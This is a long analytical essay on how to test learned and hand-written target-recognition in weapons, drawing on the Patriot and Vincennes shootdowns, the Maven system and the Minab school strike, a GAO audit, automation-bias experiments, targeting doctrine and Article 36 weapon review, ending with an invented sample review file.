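On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used the Aegis system, whose software was also hand-written. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation found that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

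Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado and the crew accepted the classification, a fault that testing the software alone could have revealed. Aboard the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude, so a test that compared its tracks with the real positions of aircraft would have found no error. Testers therefore also need to put real crews in front of the displays, under realistic time pressure, and count how often the whole system shoots at the wrong object.

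Tests should also introduce several faults at once. The Tornado had an identification fault that triggered no warning, the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes and much of its communications equipment, and the flight path happened to fit the criteria for a missile. If testers had introduced these faults one at a time, the crew might have coped with each, and even tests of pairs might have missed the failure.

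Investigators could not have measured the consistency of a learned rule from either accident, even if the software had been machine-learned. Measuring consistency requires outputs for at least two related inputs, and an accident usually provides only one input and one output. Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong, so they cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many similar cases ended well.

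A learned rule would also be harder to investigate. The British board was able to describe Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad. If a munition with a learned rule struck a bus, investigators would need the images from that flight and the parameters installed that day. They could then rerun the decision with small changes to the images and see whether the score had been close to the threshold. But the strike destroys the munition, so they could do this only if it had transmitted its images and engineers had kept a copy of the parameters.

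### Maven in use

Maven is the best-known American military system that uses learned recognition. The Pentagon established it in 2017 to detect and identify objects in images and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Maven helps military commands locate objects and directs analysts to unusual activity. The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, now combines more than 150 kinds of data and supports planning as well as targeting. Maven therefore gives people information and recommendations, and there is no public evidence that its learned recognition releases weapons by itself.

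*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%. This press figure could describe very different performance depending on how it was calculated. If 100 launchers are present and the software finds 60, it has missed 40. If it labels 100 objects as launchers and 60 are, the other 40 may include farm trucks and buses.

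Like any accuracy figure, the 60% also depends on the mix of objects, weather and cameras. It doesn't measure consistency, which testers would have to check by comparing the software's labels for the same vehicle over time.

### Drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian and Russian forces use many small attack drones that a pilot steers by radio. Jamming, hills and buildings often cut the connection shortly before the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the camera image and steers the drone for the rest of the flight. The software may be learned or hand-written, and makers do not always disclose which. Such a drone counts as semi-autonomous under the US directive as long as it attacks only the target the pilot marked.

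Testers need to know whether a drone of this kind keeps following the same object. If the pilot marks a tank and a bus drives in front of it, the software must still be following that tank after the bus has passed. Recognising tanks is only part of this task, because the software may switch to a different tank and still correctly recognise it as a tank.

Manufacturers' claims about hit rates are hard to interpret. Suppose a manufacturer says that 80 of 100 drones hit their targets. The pilots may have chosen only tanks in open ground, and the manufacturer may have left out flights on which the software never locked on. The figure also wouldn't show whether the other 20 had, for example, crashed in empty fields or followed a different vehicle. A buyer would need to know the outcome of every flight, including those the pilot called off.

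There appears to be no independently checked public figure for how often these drones switch targets. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the school strike in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer may well know the danger from experience, but this opinion doesn't measure how often it occurs.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

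A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

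The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes the role of AI as still unresolved on 23 October. What is public about the investigation comes mostly from unnamed officials, who told reporters about several failures:

- The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls and separate entrances had been visible in satellite images since about 2017. An analyst reportedly noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.
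- The administration demanded an attack on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which shortened the time for checking them.
- The Pentagon had cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.
- Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

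The last item describes what people expected of the software and does not establish that a learned model misidentified the school. The officials' account suggests that the error was already in the database when the site entered Maven. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. The company has an interest in defending its product, but no published finding contradicts these claims.

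Accounts also differ over whether Maven recommended the target. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets and it "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day, which leaves unclear who or what recommended it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven did. The head of Central Command has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

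Testing a rule's robustness to image noise or rewording would not have revealed an error in the database. If a site is recorded as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", a perfectly consistent rule will keep treating it as one. Testers could look for this kind of failure with pairs of records that differ in a relevant fact. For example, two records might describe the same compound, with a playground and a new wall included only in the second. A rule that recommends an attack in both cases has failed. Testers could also run a one-way test, in which they make the latest confirmation of a target older and check that the rule never becomes more willing to recommend an attack.

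The test should include the staff too, because some of them expected Maven to make a check they could have made themselves. Testers could hide 20 outdated records among 1,000 potential targets in an exercise and count how many reach the approved list. If 12 do, it hardly matters whether the software or the staff should have caught them. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some, but that does not show how many it missed.

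### The Government Accountability Office's survey

Official audits cover more projects than accident investigations, but usually in much less detail. On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy, which consists of ethical principles and six broad tenets. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, or specific situations in which it uses AI, many of them unrelated to weapons. GAO examined use cases, including automatic target recognition, from selected parts of the department.

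According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO asked ten Pentagon components, such as military services and agencies, about one selected AI use case each. It conducted the survey from June to August 2025, so the answers were more than a year old when published.

| Subject | Answers from ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified risks, 4 had not |
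| Requirements | 4 said that theirs did not align with the responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 said it would happen, 3 did not know |

In the first row, the six teams that had identified risks may be in a better position than the four that had not, because a team that has tested its system thoroughly should have found some. Some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A team that has barely begun testing may have no risks to report yet.

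The answers about requirements matter because testers usually test a system against its requirements. If no requirement says that trivial changes to the input must leave the output unchanged, a system can pass all its tests without anyone measuring its consistency. But the tenets are broad, and a project could have a precise requirement for robustness that its official did not connect with them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction.

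The three officials who answered "don't know" did not rule out monitoring, and somebody else may be responsible for monitoring the systems they work on. Still, it is worrying that people closely involved in a project did not know, because monitoring could reveal when a learned rule starts to fail under new conditions.

Ten answers are very weak evidence about the other projects. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% across all projects, at 95% confidence. GAO selected the cases and warns that they cannot show how widely its findings apply, so even this range has no firm basis. Because GAO asked officials about their projects and did not measure the systems' outputs, the survey establishes only that some officials gave these answers about real projects, not that any system is unreliable or inconsistent.

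GAO's findings about staffing are easier to interpret because they rest on the department's own records and officials. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan remained incomplete. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing needs and write a charter for the working council on responsible AI. The council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025.

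### How far the comparison with self-driving cars holds

Learned recognition has a longer public record in self-driving cars than in weapons, and its failures there can show how inconsistency appears in use. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

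Unstable labels therefore made the prediction of the pedestrian's path worse, even though the sensors kept detecting her. Averaging reduces the effect of a brief error in the munition described earlier, but the rest of the Uber car's software made such errors more harmful. A tester who measured only how often the label was right would have missed this. The operator was also looking at her phone, so here too the investigators had to examine the person and the software together.

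Rare failures are as hard to measure for cars as for weapons, but car companies have more use to learn from because their fleets drive on public roads every day. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Armies use most weapons far less often, and they do not publish how often they use them or how many errors occur.

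Another difference is that failures in combat may go undiscovered. A fatal road crash leaves a wreck and a police report, but a munition that strikes a vehicle behind enemy lines may leave nothing that its users can inspect. If they learn of only one wrong strike in five, the upper bound on the rate of wrong strikes after 2,995 independent flights with no known wrong strike would be about 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

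Most drivers also don't try to deceive the cars around them, whereas an enemy will look for a weapon's weaknesses and exploit them. A weapon's good record in the first months of a war may therefore be a poor guide to its performance the following year. A car can often slow down or stop when its classification of an object is uncertain. A munition over farmland can also delay its attack, but a Patriot crew who hold fire against a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it.

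The comparison is most useful as a source of test methods. Developers of self-driving cars can run new software in the background while a human or an older version drives, and record what the new software would have done. An army could do the same with an engagement rule by running it on video from surveillance drones, without connecting it to a weapon. Testers would count how often the output changes while the same vehicle stays in view and nothing relevant happens. They could do this for thousands of vehicles without knowing what each one was. The video would show real terrain and weather, but surveillance drones fly higher than a munition on its final approach, so the count would not cover the last seconds before a strike.

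## What test results contribute to human control

A test result is useful to a commander only if it affects a choice, such as where to send the munition or which cases it should refer to a person. Many diplomats and campaigners call the aim of these choices meaningful human control, which requires that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be responsible for it. The term has no agreed definition.

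US Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Bloomberg report of June 2026, carried by NDTV, describes this requirement as far short of what campaigners for meaningful human control want. The phrase "appropriate levels" doesn't specify a level, so no weapon can fail a test against it until somebody specifies one.

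*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control. These are that operators understand the weapon and the situation, that they have the means and time to intervene, that designers and testers have made the weapon predictable and reliable, and that a framework of accountability covers the weapon's whole life. Only the third mentions testing, but test results are relevant to the others too.

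### Knowledge of the likely effects

Some accounts of human control emphasise what people know. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) attributes the standard account to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Under that account, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its outcomes must trace back to a person who understood its capabilities.

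Testers can check the first condition with pairs of inputs that require different outputs, like the white flag pair. For the second condition, the commander needs failure rates for the planned conditions and a list of known weaknesses. Mathematical proofs can also help if the commander understands their terms. For example, the proof that the invented rule never releases at an estimated civilian presence of 0.87 or more gives little assurance if the estimate is often wrong.

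### Limits on target, place and time

People can also exercise control before launch by restricting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher N. G. Wood gives the example of a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a short period, in an area with no civilians or civilian objects. He thinks this may be permissible without human supervision, because artillery crews who shell a trench also make no further judgements during the bombardment.

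The commander can use the conditions covered by testing to decide which limits to set. If all the successful trials were over dry ground in daylight, the commander can rule out flights over snow and make sure the munition lands before dusk. Limits can also lower the risk without changing the rule. In the earlier example with 50 vehicles per flight, the munition failed on almost 5% of flights. Cutting the flight from thirty minutes to ten would reduce the number of vehicles to about 17 and the failure rate to about 1.7% of flights.

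Limiting a weapon to certain conditions works only if the operator or the weapon can detect when those conditions no longer hold. Fog can form within thirty minutes, so a munition limited to clear air must be able to detect fog and stop.

### The ability to intervene

According to Nayak and colleagues, Roff and Moyes require deliberate human judgement over each engagement. An operator can't deliberate over every vehicle on a busy road, so many designs would refer only doubtful cases to the operator. The decision margin can help to define which cases are doubtful.

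For the invented rule, the typical input errors given earlier (0.02, 0.05 and 0.15) produce a typical error of about 0.46 in the score. Suppose the commander wants the rule to release by itself only if errors have less than a 1% chance of pushing the score below zero. The score must then be at least 2.33 typical errors above zero, or about 1.08. The vehicle in the example scores 0.7, so the decision now goes to a human.

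This gives the operator a heavy workload. If the inputs are independent and uniform, 78% of the cases that the rule used to release now go to the operator. Halving the error in the estimate of civilians lowers the threshold to 0.58 and the share to about 50%. Better sensors can therefore give the operator more time per case, which matters because the Patriot crew had only about a minute.

Nayak and colleagues try to express control over cyber weapons as one number, a weighted average of scores from 0 to 1 for understanding, prediction, the ability to override, time to intervene and later audit. They admit that the average can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 0.60 for override and 1 for everything else averages 0.88. This is just above the 0.875 threshold they calculate for one kind of target, even though they want an override score of at least 0.93. The weights are illustrative,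 but any average would have this problem, so reviewers should check each element separately.

### Orders given in advance

Hepworth and colleagues object that continuous human control is impractical in war. An enemy can jam the connection, and waiting for an operator loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. They prefer "meaningful human command", a term they credit to Devitt. Her version uses advance control directives, modelled on patients' instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, in which a commander sets out the purpose, method and desired result, and subordinates decide how to act within those bounds.

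They concede that mission command does not transfer fully to machines. For example, a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the two can't trust each other. They also claim that a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment, so responsibility never disappears. This chain shows that somebody chose to send the munition, but not that this person could have foreseen a strike on a bus.

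Violation rates can help a commander decide what not to delegate. Suppose a rule passes 300 independent invariance tests in which testers reword its orders, but fails 15% of the one-way tests on civilian harm in which a violation was possible. The commander might let the rule interpret orders but leave judgements about civilians to a person. The 300 passes support a violation rate below 1%, though only for rewordings like those tested.

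### Is predictable behaviour enough?

Wood argues that a weapon has to be predictable to be reliable, because a user who can't foresee what it will do in a situation has no grounds for relying on it there. There is also a legal argument for predictability. Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if attackers use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military objective, and it is hard to see how anyone could direct a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

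Wood compares opaque AI systems to combat assault dogs, which can be highly reliable although nobody can read their minds. A failure rate from enough representative trials lets a commander predict how often a system will fail without foreseeing or explaining every output. Control by limits or advance orders depends on such predictions. An operator who judges every strike separately depends on them less, because they can reject a surprising recommendation.

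Predictability is not sufficient for control. An anti-radiation missile locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Wood writes that such missiles "predictably misbehave" near civilian transmitters, and he blames the users who fire them there. His example supports the objection that predictable weapons can operate without anyone judging the attack, because everybody can know what the missile will do without anyone asking whether there are civilian transmitters nearby.

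A defender of advance control can answer that somebody should make this judgement before launch, as in the trench example. I find the comparison with artillery less convincing the longer the weapon flies.

An artillery shell lands within a minute or two of firing, and observers can stop the bombardment between shells. An autonomous munition may strike a trench half an hour after launch, when the soldiers there may have surrendered. Testers can find out whether the munition would then refrain from attacking, but their results can't establish that anyone considered, before launching it, whether the soldiers might surrender.

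### Reliability of the weapon and of its users

Wood also argues that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, not how reliable it is in general. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a swamp and more often still in a desert. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the rifle will have fewer problems than a novice. Wood would compare soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones, rather than machines with humans.

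The point about conditions is sound, and the usual engineering definition of reliability already includes it. The point about users is more contentious. Wood reasons that reliability requires predictability, which depends on who is predicting, as a dog's owner can foresee behaviour that surprises a stranger. But if a munition strikes the wrong vehicle on 3% of flights over certain farmland, it does so whether or not its users expect it, unless their knowledge changes what they do.

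Testers could use a simulator to measure how much of expert crews' advantage over novices comes from refusing unsuitable requests to launch a munition. Suppose both crews receive the same 2,000 requests and may refuse any of them. Wrong strikes result from 1% of the experts' launches and 4% of the novices'. The testers then make both crews launch in identical situations. If both rates are now 4%, the experts' advantage came from refusing unsuitable requests. If the experts still do better, they must also be preparing or operating the munition better.

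Users can compensate only for weaknesses they know about. The anti-radiation missile's weakness is easy to explain to a crew. But if a learned rule responds to ruts in the mud and no tester has discovered this, even an excellent crew has no reason to avoid muddy fields. A manufacturer could also use Wood's view to blame every wrong strike on the crew's choice of conditions. To prevent this, testers should report the weapon's failure rate under each set of conditions separately from how well crews choose the conditions.

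### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to a system's actions. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible actions *z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), the entropy of the action *Z* is:

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

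The human's share is the part of this uncertainty that remains when one knows everything the machine did. If the machine only labels objects and a person decides whether to attack, the share is:

human share = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Y* is the machine's label. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator goes against its label in 10% of cases of each kind. The uncertainty about the action is 1 bit before one knows the label and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the human's share is 47%. If the operator goes against the label in only 1% of cases, the share is 8%. An operator who always follows the machine has a share of zero, even with full authority to overrule it.

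Douer and Meyer then model a rational operator who has some information that the machine lacks. They rate how well the operator and the machine each distinguish targets from other objects by detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two. As the machine's sensitivity rises, its label becomes better evidence, so the operator has less reason to overrule it. Once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20%, and at more than three times, it is close to zero.

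Their formulas also show that an operator can approve most of a machine's errors without being lazy or biased. In their example, 20% of objects are targets. If the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the operator a sensitivity of 1, then at the same false-alarm rate of about 7%, the machine finds 69% of targets and the unaided operator finds 32%. The operator's share is then about 20%, and a perfectly rational operator would approve about 80% of the harmless objects that the machine labels as targets. The 80% figure depends on the example's values, which treat a wrong attack as only two-thirds as bad as a missed target.

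The share can rise again if the operator and the machine's designers value outcomes differently. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the modelled share is below 10% if their thresholds are similar, but 40% to 50% if they differ by more than a factor of ten.

Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may have very little influence. This is convincing, but a high share of influence isn't necessarily good. An operator has a share of 100% if they ignore the machine and toss a coin, but a share near zero if they check every case carefully and agree with an excellent machine. The share is also an average over many cases, so it is a poor basis for judging blame for one strike. An average share of 8% does little to excuse an operator who could have prevented a strike on a bus by refusing approval.

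These values come from a model, not from measurements of real crews. The calculation assumes that the operator is rational and knows how well the machine performs, that performance stays the same over time, and that there is always enough time to decide. Testers could replace some of these assumptions with data by measuring the machine alone, the operators alone and both together on the same cases.

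### Do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both errors in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

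Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

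Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. However, their main measure counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it can't separate bias from sensible use of advice. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing, so many participants had good reason to want help.

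Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
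| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public sample. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, although the adjusted estimate takes practice scores into account. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. Two of the three researchers had also run the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication.

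Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups, making it much more common than automation bias. That figure seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the participant's first answer. Advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% would otherwise mean that participants rejected nearly all correct advice. This is implausible because the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so correct advice would usually have matched their first answers.

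Neither experiment resembles combat very closely, because participants were answering a survey and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The results show that groups of users differ more reliably than they show how often a real crew would approve a wrong target. A weapon's testers therefore need to test the people who will operate it.

More reliable machines may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row may no longer be checking when a wrong one appears.

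### Showing operators the uncertainty

One possible remedy is to show operators how uncertain or unstable an output is. Along with the label "launcher", the screen could show that the score is close to the threshold or that the label has changed three times in two seconds.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others, so treating them differently could not improve the cadets' answers. The result shows that information about testing can affect what trained people do, but not that a warning about a particular case helps them find errors.

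Whether such a warning helps depends on how well it identifies errors. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and the operator has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random would find two errors on average. If the screen marks the 20 least stable recommendations and these include seven of the errors, the operator can find all seven. But if most errors are stable, like the confident misidentifications that Shaya found at unfamiliar radar angles, the marked cases might include only one. The display would then do worse than random checking, and the operator might trust the other nine errors more because they carried no warning.

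Testers can measure this by giving some crews the label alone and others the label with a warning, using the same cases. They should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because a display that makes operators refuse everything would also reduce wrong approvals. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people verify outputs independently. Romeo and Conti also warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demand too much attention. For the munition, a second camera view might therefore be more useful than a more detailed score.

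### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems.

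The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. However, the statement does not define a critical decision, and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every attack.

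Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when the operator runs out of time. In Douer and Meyer's model, both arrangements give the human the same share, because the model ignores time. For example, a system might wrongly select 100 vehicles, and the operator might have time to judge only 60 and reject 80% of those. If every attack needs approval, the operator wrongly approves 12, and the 40 attacks the operator has no time to judge do not happen. If attacks proceed unless the operator stops them, the operator stops 48 and the system strikes 52 vehicles, more than four times the 12 struck under approval.

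The experiments with aircraft tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they notice an error when nothing prompts them to act, which Kahn and colleagues name as a limitation. A person monitoring an AI system that starts attacks by itself would have to notice errors without a prompt. Before an army moves a crew from approving attacks to monitoring them, it could test both arrangements with the same crew, errors and time limits, and count the wrong strikes under each.

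## What legal review requires of the tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires its parties to review the legality of every new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a state that buys a munition abroad must review it even if the seller has already done so. The reviewer must determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 prescribes no procedure or tests, and states don't have to publish the results.

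The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the protocol. They would still have to review their weapons if the duty were part of customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as legally binding. The ICRC has long argued that every state must review its weapons, because every state is forbidden to use unlawful ones and can't identify them without checking. Sceptics reply that few states are known to review weapons systematically, and that some may do so only as a matter of policy.

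The ICRC's argument shows that skipping a review is reckless, but a ban on using unlawful weapons is not quite the same as a duty to follow a review procedure. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It also said that accepting the expert group's text did not mean accepting that the wording reflected settled customary law.

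The duty also may not cover software that only advises people. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes a continuing debate over whether decision support systems count as means or methods of warfare. If they don't, a state could review a missile without reviewing the learned rule that recommended its target.

### What the reviewer needs to know

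Under Protocol I, attackers must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the protocol requires. For artillery, reviewers can look at how far shells land from where the crew aimed. This isn't enough for a munition with a learned rule, because it may select a bus by mistake and hit it accurately.

The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the rule selects the wrong object under each set of conditions, and whether its output changes when a legally relevant fact changes. To judge whether users can limit the effects, the reviewer also needs tests of whether the munition stays inside its area, stops when its time runs out and aborts on command when the radio signal is weak.

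A weapon can be lawful even when a particular attack with it is not. A rifle is still a lawful weapon if a soldier uses it to shoot civilians. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and don't have to anticipate every misuse, while commanders remain responsible for each attack. This division is less clear for an autonomous weapon, because its engagement rule determines some of what soldiers used to decide during the attack. A reviewer who examines only the warhead and the guidance would leave the rule to be assessed by a commander who may know much less about the software.

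The type of target also affects how much the tests can establish. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A classifier can recognise the bus correctly every time without indicating whether it is a lawful target. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Recognition tests would then establish much more of what the reviewer needs to know, although nearby civilians would still have to be considered.

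### Should there be a maximum error rate?

International humanitarian law sets no numerical limit on how often an autonomous weapon may select the wrong target. A reviewer who chose a limit of 1% for wrong strikes would have to justify that figure. A case about particular attacks, rather than a weapon review, illustrates why. In 2011, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because they treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as evidence of unlawful shelling. In 2012, the appeals judges held that the trial judges had not justified the 200-metre standard, and a majority overturned the convictions.

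States can agree on numerical limits for weapon failures when they choose to. The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). An amended protocol to that treaty sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. These limits are easier to test than a limit on wrong strikes would be, because a mine's self-destruct mechanism doesn't have to distinguish a launcher from a truck.

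A fixed limit would prevent manufacturers from lowering the standard after disappointing results, and it would let governments compare weapons. Almost any weapon can pass a requirement to be "adequately reliable" if nobody defines "adequately".

A single error rate treats all errors alike, although striking a school bus is much worse than striking the wrong model of tank. The rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the trials. A commander might take a 1% limit as permission to strike the wrong vehicle once in every hundred attacks, although the law still requires feasible precautions in every attack. Reviewers could avoid much of this trouble by setting a limit before testing begins for one weapon, one type of error and stated conditions, but they would still have to justify the number they chose.

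### Humans, existing weapons or stated conditions

One way to justify a numerical threshold is to require that the weapon do at least as well as a human. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes the argument for automation behind this comparison, which is that more accurate systems would cause less unintended harm and that people often break the law because of emotion or bias. But the result depends on which human the testers choose, because a Patriot crew with one minute to decide is much easier to outperform than an analyst with a whole day.

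The comparison also requires many cases. Suppose people wrongly select 2% of trucks and the rule wrongly selects 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, testers need about 1,800 independent cases for people and another 1,800 for the rule. A lower error rate per truck does not necessarily mean fewer wrong strikes, because the rule may evaluate more trucks. A crew that evaluates ten trucks a day at a 2% error rate makes one mistake every five days on average, while munitions that evaluate 500 trucks a day at 1% make five mistakes a day.

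Others would compare the weapon with the ones it replaces. Commanders have to make this comparison anyway, because Protocol I requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If the only alternative is unguided artillery, a munition that strikes the wrong vehicle on 3% of flights might spare many civilians. But if the army would otherwise not attack at all, every wrong strike adds to the harm. An army with very inaccurate artillery could also use this standard to justify almost any replacement.

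A standard tied to stated conditions fits Article 36 best, since the reviewer has to consider whether use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A munition might be acceptable against launchers in an empty desert but not in a town. A manufacturer could abuse this standard by stating conditions so narrow that the munition passes easily but the army can hardly ever use it as tested. The reviewer should therefore find out how often those conditions occur where the army expects to fight.

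### A worked review file

The file below combines the tests a reviewer might request for the munition over farmland. It is not an official form, and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Attacks on mobile missile launchers over open farmland, by day, on flights of up to ten minutes |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with frozen parameters, a release threshold of 0.95 and a named onboard processor |
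| Tested conditions | 600 independent flights over dry ground in clear air, with no wrong release; no flights in fog or over snow |
| Perturbation results | Brightness changed by up to 10% in 400 scenes: 12 outputs moved from release to referral, and none moved towards release |
| Violation rate | Ruts added beside 320 farm trucks that had produced "hold": four outputs changed to release, or 1.25% |
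| Known failures | Mistakes some trucks beside deep ruts for launchers; does not take account of civilians near a launcher |
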